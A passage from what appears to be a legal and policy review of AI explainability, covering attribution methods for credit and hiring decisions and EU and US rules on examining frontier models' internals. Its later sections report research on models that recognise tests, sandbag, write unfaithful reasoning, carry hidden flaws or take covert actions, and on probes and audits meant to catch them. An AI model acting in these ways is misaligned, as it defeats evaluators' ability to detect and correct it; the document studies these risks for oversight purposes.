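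Reasons can also change when the bank keeps the same method but retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a lender whose model uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely correlated. The model can predict equally well by relying mainly on either, and small random differences in training may decide which. They prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect each model, stay the same across retrained models and avoid ties. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

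They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general. It is riskier for a refusal notice, because US law requires the notice to state the factors the creditor actually scored, and only one model scored the applicant. The bank could solve this by basing its decisions on the average of all 25 models. They also rank features by importance across a whole dataset, so the 68% does not show how many individual notices would change.

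### The choice of comparison

Even with one model and one method, the reasons given for a refusal depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. Suppose a model adds 0.3 points of risk for each percentage point of available credit an applicant uses, and 0.5 points for each $1,000 her income falls below a fixed level. A refused applicant uses 90% of her credit and earns $28,000.

The bank could compare her with an approved customer who uses 30% of his credit and earns $45,000. Her credit use then accounts for 18 points of the difference and her income for 8.5. If the bank instead compares her with a customer who uses 80% and earns $90,000, her credit use accounts for 3 points and her income for 31. Both calculations are correct, but the main reason for the refusal changes from her credit use to her income.

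Averaging over many customers, as the US commentary does, reduces the room for choice but does not remove it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would let a validator reproduce an explanation but would not settle which comparison an applicant is entitled to.

### Why a large share may not help an applicant

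Applicants often read a reason for refusal as advice about what to change. A SHAP value can be useless for this purpose. Suppose two models both predict a 30% risk for an applicant who earns $28,000 and a 10% risk at the reference income of $45,000, with everything else equal. In both models, the SHAP value for income is 20 percentage points. In one model the risk falls steadily between those incomes, while in the other it first rises to 33% at $32,000. Earning $4,000 more would lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first model but raise it under the second, and she can't tell from the SHAP value which model the bank uses.

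In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem affects every method that is both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. They call a method complete if its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if it treats each feature separately when the model just adds up the features' separate effects.

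Take any rule for guessing, from a feature's share, whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it recognises a model of one kind, and its specificity is the lowest probability for the other. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, so the rule is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a flexible family, such as neural networks, and that the baseline includes values some distance from the applicant's own.

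A worst-case guarantee may matter little in practice if the worst case is rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real datasets and tested whether SHAP indicated the direction in which a feature should change. It did little better than chance. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the predictions.

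The result is a bigger problem for a bank that presents SHAP values as advice than for one whose notices only list what separated an applicant from approved customers, since Shapley values measure something close to that separation.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) respond to such results by giving up completeness. They start from very simple models, for which they think the right attribution is obvious, and add these attributions together to explain complex models. Their method does not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not apply to it, but they do not show that applicants would get better advice.

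### When the explainer and the applicant are opponents

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, bases its argument on a difference in incentives. A developer looking for a fault in a model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision may not. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the comparison group. Each choice may be defensible, but together they let the bank select an explanation that is hard to contest, and the applicant has no true explanation to compare it with.

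Bordt and colleagues think that having an outside examiner check the bank's explanations would achieve little. An examiner with limited access can only check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner who can query the model freely would do better to test its decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant. They conclude that if society is unwilling to leave a company any discretion, it should forbid black-box models for that use and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

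Their argument is strongest for ranked lists of features. A counterfactual is more definite. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her had she used 30% of her credit, an expert can rerun the model and check whether that is true. But the bank can still pick the least embarrassing of several true counterfactuals. Legislators could reduce this freedom without banning black boxes by fixing the method and comparison group in advance, though one choice will not suit every model.

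A bank's interests also partly align with those of its applicants. It loses money when a clerical error leads it to refuse a good customer, so it has a reason to help find such errors. It has much less reason to help an applicant prove discrimination.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a more general case against post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it does not know which ones. A short scorecard avoids this problem because the calculation that produces the score is also the explanation.

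Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models predict less well. She argues that this is not generally true for structured data with meaningful features, such as credit files. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Her team also built an interpretable model for a 2018 competition organised by the credit-scoring company FICO. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best black-box models.

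These results show that a bank should not assume it needs a black box, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model may not always be negligible. The competition data had only 23 prepared features, whereas a large lender may have hundreds of features and millions of past loans. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money to such a lender. The sensible test is for each bank to build both kinds of model on its own data and compare their accuracy.

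Some difficulties remain even with an interpretable model. The principal reasons drawn from the scorecard with a pass mark of 200 changed with the comparison group, even though anyone could read its points. A scorecard can also discriminate, for example by deducting points for certain postcodes, but an examiner can see the deduction. Rudin's argument is least helpful where a company wants to use a language model, because a short scorecard cannot process the text of a job application.

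### Tests tied to legal purposes

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test explanation tools for lenders. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), covers seven companies' tools and open-source methods. The researchers measured whether a tool could identify the inputs behind a refusal, partly by changing those inputs and recording how the prediction changed. Some tools did this reliably even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

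This is more encouraging for lenders than the theorems, because it concerns what they have to do when they write a refusal notice. The results for discrimination were weaker. Some tools identified inputs connected with disparities between groups, but removing those inputs did little to reduce the disparities. Automated searches for alternative models worked better.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten explanation methods without running any of them. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including stability, resistance to manipulation and whether the method names only features that affect the output. ChatGPT-4o proposed the first scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. A legal expert among them decided which properties each article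 of the Act requires. In the final score for an article, they gave full weight to mandatory properties and less to optional or partial ones, and they excluded methods unsuited to the article's purpose.

SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, for the affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86. Applying the same formula to LIME's ratings gives 0.40. SHAP also had the highest overall scores for interpretation and oversight (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

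These figures summarise expert opinion and do not measure how often an explanation is right. The researchers warn that they do not prove compliance. Some ratings are generous. SHAP received 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues had fooled it in most cases. The legal half of the framework is also disputable, since it treats faithfulness and stability as mandatory under Article 86, which mentions neither. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which method a company might try first, but a market surveillance authority should not accept a score of 0.80 as evidence that an explanation is adequate.

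### When a language model makes the decision

Suppose the language model rating job applications from 1 to 10 gives one applicant a 3. Feature attribution can divide that rating among the application's tokens, which are the words and parts of words that the model reads. In a 600-word application, each token's share will usually be small, and the meaning of a sentence usually comes from several words together. Deleting words at random also produces broken text, and the model may react differently to it than to a real application. The disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found on news articles came from a much smaller model, but it gives no reason to trust attributions for this one.

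The employer can learn more by changing a whole fact, such as the applicant's university or first name, and asking for the rating again. Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the employer would need to repeat the test and compare averages. This is slow, but it gives direct evidence of what affects the rating.

The employer could also ask the model for its reasons, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. These explanations are the easiest to obtain and the most persuasive. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether the written reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note attributing it to a Stanford professor. When a hint changed the model's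 answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Other tests give lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models justified the same answer to both, which cannot be right. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but well below 1% for several stronger models. The two studies measure different failures, since a model can be consistent and still omit what influenced it. All these models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

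The closest study to the hiring example is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Karvonen and Marks. They gave language models CVs with realistic details about the employer and instructions to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. The researchers found it by comparing decisions on matched CVs, then reduced it to below 2.5% by altering activation patterns connected with race and gender. This is a rare example of work on model internals serving an aim of discrimination law.

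A stated reason can still be useful if someone checks it. If the model writes that an applicant lacks a required licence, a recruiter can look for the licence and, if it is missing, reject the applicant on that ground. The recruiter's decision then rests on that reason, whether or not it caused the model's rating. If nobody checks the reason, the applicant has no assurance that it explains why the model gave the rating, however plausible it sounds.

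### Which legal purposes the methods serve

To correct an error, an applicant mainly needs to see the data the company used. A ranked list of reasons points to the entries that seem to matter most, but it may leave out the one that is wrong. Checking all the data, which people in the EU can request under the GDPR, is safer. Rerunning the model with the corrected entry then shows whether the mistake changed the outcome.

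People contesting a decision need a claim that they can hold the company to. Counterfactual explanations serve this purpose fairly well if someone independent can rerun the model. SHAP values are good enough to show an applicant which factors to dispute, but whether a factor ranks second or third often depends on the comparison group. A language model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of why it reached a decision, so a court should give it little weight unless tests with altered inputs support it.

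None of these methods can show that a model doesn't discriminate, and a manipulated explanation can completely hide the use of race. To test for discrimination, regulators need the model's decisions on many real applicants and on pairs of applications that differ only in a protected characteristic or something closely connected with it.

Post-hoc explanations are most useful to validators, because they want to find faults and can use several methods at once. If SHAP and LIME give conflicting explanations of a credit model, a validator can investigate and resolve the conflict by changing the model's inputs. With a language model, this approach covers only the situations the validator thinks to test.

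## What current frontier AI rules ask about model internals

The developer of a frontier model has its weights and can record every activation, so rules for developers could require evidence that a bank or hospital renting the model could not supply.

Suppose an outside evaluator suspects that a new model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. A rule could require the developer to give the evaluator access to the model's activations. It could require someone to analyse them, for instance by training a probe to detect when the model recognises a test. Or it could require the developer to draw a conclusion from the analysis, such as whether the good behaviour is likely to continue after release. Requiring access does not oblige anyone to do the analysis, and a developer could analyse a model thoroughly but ignore the results when deciding whether to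 release it.

The EU has the most detailed rules. The AI Act imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models and further duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. These rules and California's frontier law compare as follows.

| Rule | Access to internals | Analysis of internals | Conclusion from the analysis |
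|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Not required | Required only on a literal reading of one phrase | Not required |
| Evaluation before release (Article 55 and the Code) | Required where appropriate | Not expressly required, but "state of the art" may come to include it | Not required, though the provider must justify the release |
| Outside testing after release (the Code) | Not required | Not required | Not required |
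| Serious-incident reports (the Code) | Not required | Root-cause analysis required, by any suitable method | A cause, which need not be internal |
| Evaluation by the Commission (Article 92) | Required if the Commission requests it | Left to the Commission | Left to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Documentation and evaluation under the AI Act

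Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found. They must give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the main design choices.

Annex XI also requires providers to describe "the relevance of the different parameters", "as applicable". The same ambiguous phrase appears in the Act's list for high-risk systems. Providers will presumably take "parameters" to mean design choices, not weights.

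The Commission can amend Annex XI in response to technological developments. It could therefore add findings about model internals to the required documentation without proposing a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council could object.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article mentions adversarial testing but does not limit providers to behavioural tests.

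### What the Code of Practice asks evaluators to do

The Code was published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

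The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers models with systemic risk. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its examples include benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored model is an example of a model organism. Interpretability is not among the Measure's examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and a study of a model's internals would fit the chapter's broad definition of an evaluation.

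Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (logits are the raw scores used to choose a model's next word). Under the glossary's definitions, "including" introduces the minimum required, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The provider must therefore supply activations if evaluators cannot properly assess a risk without them. But it can still argue that they are unnecessary for a given evaluation, and it must consider the security risks of wider access.

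Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators must get the same standard of access. The provider does not need outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The provider must tell the AI Office what access its evaluators had, unless the outside evaluators report this themselves. The AI Office can therefore find out whether the provider's own staff studied activations that outsiders did not see.

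After a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give suitable outside evaluators free access for continued testing. This access covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and each model's written reasoning where it exists. The measure does not list activations or gradients. An evaluator who suspects that the model is hiding something may therefore have less access to its internals after release than before.

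The Code also requires evaluations to be rigorous. According to the glossary, a provider could show this by, for example, using reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". A provider could demonstrate rigour without such traces, but if it relied on them, it would need evidence that they are faithful, and Anthropic's experiments with hints give reason to doubt that they are. The provider could look for this evidence in the model's internals, but it could also run more experiments like Anthropic's.

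Appendix 3.2 is more demanding. It requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). The suggested techniques include further training, better prompts and more computing time. Further training changes a model's weights but doesn't require anyone to understand them. But if these techniques fail to expose a deceptive model, the provider may have to look for a technique that does.

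### Explainability as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic risk, along with many others such as weak security and the number of users. Providers must consider these sources when they identify a model's risks, but they do not have to remove each one. A provider could acknowledge that nobody fully understands its model and still conclude that strong safeguards make the overall risk acceptable.

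The provider must give the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. None of this has to be based on the model's internals.

If the provider studies the model's internals as part of an evaluation, it has to report any results relevant to understanding the risks. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to discourage such studies, since a provider that never looks for signs of deception has no awkward findings to disclose. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods limits this incentive only if the AI Office enforces that duty.

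The Code comes closest to requiring an explanation of a model's behaviour in its rules on serious incidents. Measure 9.2 requires a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records, for example, the provider might trace the deletion to an ambiguous instruction and a missing permission check and stop there, which could be a perfectly good analysis. But if the same instruction usually caused no trouble, an investigator would want to know what was different this time, and the answer might be in the model's activations.

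### What "state of the art" could come to include

The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available, so a technique can be state of the art before most providers adopt it. The Commission's request for standards on high-risk systems used a much narrower definition, based on consolidated findings.

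Some developers already use interpretability in their evaluations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, describes how Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview recognised when it was being evaluated. The model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning 0.8% of the time. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, so the accuracy of the second figure is hard to judge. Anthropic also suppressed the patterns connected with this awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This is stronger evidence that the patterns affect behaviour than a probe alone can give.

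Apollo Research argue that outside evaluators now need activations to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and suggest that guidelines on the Code could include this. They test models for deception on behalf of the leading developers, so they would benefit from such a rule, but their argument fits the Code's wording well. If a developer's own staff use activations to check whether a model is behaving differently because it recognises a test, it is hard to argue that outsiders investigating the same question do not need them.

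A provider could reply that there are other ways to deal with the problem. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo Research edited the model's written reasoning to remove references to being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This required more access than an ordinary customer has, but not access to activations. However, the method can only deal with suspicions that the model writes down, and Anthropic's results suggest that many are never written.

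Even if this argument succeeds for deception, it will not extend to every risk. A controlled study of novices using a model is a more direct way to find out whether it helps them make a biological weapon than examining its activations. A provider also may not need the latest method if a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Interpretability might therefore become part of the state of the art for some evaluations without becoming a general requirement.

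A provider must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. Measure 7.6 gives a major improvement in evaluation methods as an example, so a reliable new test for hidden aims could force a provider to reassess a model it released months earlier.

Under Article 55, providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. If that standard adopted the narrower definition from the Commission's earlier request, providers could wait until interpretability methods were well established before using them.

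### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. If a provider has already studied its model's internals, the Commission could ask for the results. Ordering a new study under Article 91 would be harder, because the article is about supplying information.

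Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluations of a model to check compliance, if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Like the rules for inspecting high-risk systems, the article does not mention weights.

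The Commission filled this gap in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It can now request access that includes model weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This most naturally covers reading a model's activations and altering them to see how its behaviour changes, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability need to do to establish causes. The Commission can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

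The Commission's power to access model internals is much stronger than notified bodies' last-resort power over high-risk systems. But the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the regulation does not require the Commission to analyse the internals it can access.

Whether the Commission does so will depend largely on its staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, only 40 people at the office worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous twelve months. This sensible precaution may count against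 some of the most experienced evaluators, since many learned to do this work by testing models for the companies that build them.

The Commission first wrote to more than 30 AI companies to ask about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests, reported in August, followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. The subjects that the Commission's spokesman described do not specifically include model internals, though a company could mention interpretability in its answer.

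### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify how developers should assess a model or what access they should give evaluators, so a developer can comply without studying its model's internals.

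The law could still indirectly require such a study, because developers must follow their own published frameworks. If a developer promised to look for signs of deception in a model's activations before release and then skipped the check, California could seek a penalty. The developer could avoid the penalty by promising less, or by revising its framework and publishing its reasons for the change.

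Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Detecting signs of deception with a probe would probably not trigger this duty by itself, because the definition depends on what the model has done. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a broadly similar approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

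The federal government has no comparable law, but in September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so an auditor who wanted to examine a model's activations would need the company's cooperation.

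## Proposals to require interpretability evidence

No rule in force clearly requires developers of frontier models to study the models' internals before release and report the findings. Several researchers and the head of one leading developer have proposed steps toward such a rule. They want interpretability evidence, meaning findings about a model's internals that support a claim about its safety. The proposals differ mainly in how much of this evidence a developer would have to supply.

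| Proposal | What the developer would supply | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An account of how it used interpretability to test the model | Competitors and the public |
| Access for auditors | The model, under security controls, with documents and code | Outside auditors |
| Audits of mechanisms | Access to the computations behind a stated safety property, and corrections where they are faulty | Technical auditors and experts in the field of use |
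| Demonstrated understanding | Its reasons for believing that it knows what kind of model it trained, and why | An evaluator, not yet specified |

### Disclosure and access

The mildest proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he suggests that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes requiring the tests themselves for now, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He expects disclosure to help companies learn from each other and to show outsiders which ones behave responsibly.

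Under the disclosure rule Amodei suggested, a company that ran no interpretability tests could comply by saying so. Nobody would have to check the other companies' reports, so a single hasty experiment might look much like a thorough investigation. Anthropic has worked on interpretability since its founding and would probably compare well, which gives Amodei, its chief executive, an interest in the rule. California has since adopted a disclosure law roughly like the one he suggested, but it does not require developers to report anything about interpretability.

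*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting outside auditors examine AI models directly. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper also proposes giving auditors "outside-the-box" information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. The auditor would produce the findings and have to disclose the access and methods behind them.

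Auditors can get much of the benefit of white-box access without understanding how the model works. Gradients let them search efficiently for inputs that make it misbehave. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can bring back an ability that safety training had only suppressed. Auditors can also alter the model's activations, which may expose a backdoor even if they never guess the phrase that triggers it. Access would therefore be useful even if mechanistic interpretability made no further progress.

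Developers fear that an auditor might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could also write tests using a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. None of these measures removes the risk entirely, since some combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling developers' objections to particular requests. The European Commission can already demand this level of access, but only for its own evaluations.

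### Audits of a model's mechanisms

Auditors with access still need to know what to look for and when to be satisfied. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 conference paper, sets eight requirements for an audit. Experts in the field where the AI is used define the safety property, and technical auditors find and validate the circuits responsible for it. The explanation must make sense in the experts' own terms and include an estimate of how much it covers. If the developer corrects a fault, someone must verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

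Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest diagnoses, and its doctors want the model to ignore whether a patient has insurance. Auditors would look for computations that connect insurance status to the diagnosis, and would intervene on them to confirm the connection. They might tell the doctors that these computations account for 70% of the effect of insurance status on the diagnosis. After the developer removed the connection, the auditors would check that it did not return after the next round of training, and that the model could still answer questions about the cost of treatment.

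According to the paper, current methods fail two critical requirements. They cannot automatically locate the relevant circuits at scale, or translate them faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. If a regulator adopted the paper's whole list of requirements today, no developer of a frontier model could meet it.

Lan and colleagues want people to audit interpretability research itself. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare. Such differences can arise even within a standard technique such as activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the behaviour carries over. Measuring the result differently can change which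 components seem most important.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failures and objections, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. One guideline might require the random-weights test that some saliency maps failed. They do not want anyone to rely on the guidelines until researchers have tested them in practice, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

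### Understanding as a condition of release

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) proposes the most demanding standard, which would test how well a developer understands its own model. The developer would have to explain what sort of model it had trained and why training had produced it, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger does not say what should happen to a developer that fails, but a safety standard of this kind would in effect be a condition of release. He would accept evidence from mechanistic interpretability or other good reasons for confidence in the training process.

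Hubinger makes this proposal because a deceptive model would try to pass any test of its behaviour. Catching such a model could be harder than training an honest one. If safety came to mean passing behavioural tests, developers would have little reason to work on making models honest. He limits this argument to a model's aims. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he repeats that behavioural tests are probably adequate for capabilities, which are harder for a model to hide when developers fine-tune it to display them.

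Hubinger admits that nobody knows how a developer could prove that it understands its model. The developer might predict how the model will behave on new tasks, but it could do that without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching what it does. Another possible test is causal scrubbing, which scrambles whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same, but a developer could pass by claiming that every part of the model is relevant to everything. A commenter replied that the research group Redwood was experimenting with penalties for larger explanations, which would count against that claim.

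In a later comment, Hubinger suggested a weaker version that would require developers to explain each failure after it happened. He acknowledges that this would come too late for an unrecoverable failure. His suggestion resembles the root-cause analysis in the EU's Code of Practice, except that the Code accepts explanations that do not concern the model's internals.

### What the evidence has shown so far

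Anthropic tested its methods in 2025 with an auditing game. A "red team" gave a model a hidden flaw, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded, and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team that had no access to data. This supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because a team that can search the training data may find a flaw without examining any activations. The investigators also had good reason to expect a flaw, as with the backdoored models.

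Probes have produced more precise results. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes distinguished honest responses from strategically deceptive ones, scoring 0.96 to 0.999 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. If 100 of a model's 100,000 responses were deceptive, probes with these rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest responses, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. The flags would be useful for deciding what to investigate, but a single flag would be weak evidence of deception.

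Developers have also begun to report such work on their own frontier models, often in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Lan and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a practical use of steering, which means altering activations to change a model's behaviour. Anthropic has studied whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested, and Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than complex methods. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has largely given up trying to understand models completely and instead does work it can check on practical tasks.

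Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos Preview are probably the best example of what interpretability evidence can add. Suppressing this awareness increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, which gave evaluators a specific reason to trust the model's good behaviour less. It would be much harder to use the same methods to justify trusting a model more.

### Showing that a danger is absent

A regulator would like to know before release that a model has no hidden objective. Amodei reports that researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

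In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they had not missed a circuit for deception. One reader replied that people could run only the 99.9% they understood. Another objected that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they address. Nanda added that something harmful could also be hidden in the part researchers believe they understand.

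Casper and colleagues describe a more modest way to check that something is absent from a model. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' political views. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to that difference. The classifier might have failed to detect the information, but the auditor at least knows what to look for, which may not be the case with a hidden objective.

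Seth and Sankarapu point out that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that conceals an objective throughout testing from one that has no hidden objective, because both produce the same record. They overstate what current law demands, since neither the EU's Code nor California's SB 53 requires proof that a hidden objective is absent. But their point gives auditors a reason to examine a model's internals.

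### The case against a mandate

Some critics think the research programme itself is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out a great deal, including the unusual cases in which many risks arise. They also cite a study of a 70-billion-parameter model in which researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, but the explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

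This is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation of a frontier model. It is a weaker objection to evidence about a model's internals in general, because representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, also uses internals. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. The probes and steering experiments have much in common with this approach. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

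The critics' pessimism about scale is also open to dispute. According to Seth and Sankarapu, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats scale as an unsolved problem that may be tractable.

Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to provide them for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He accuses some advocates of holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. But he would keep interpretability as one safeguard among several, since it may catch problems that other methods miss. His view counts against letting a developer release a model because a scan found no problems, but it is compatible with requiring a scan alongside other tests.

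A mandate could also make the evidence less reliable. If release depended on a probe's score, a developer might train its model to produce activations that scored well, even if they had little to do with how the model behaved. Even an honest team could mislead a regulator by trying many analyses and submitting the most convincing one. Lan and colleagues warn of "interpretability illusions", explanations that look right but fail when tested on other data.

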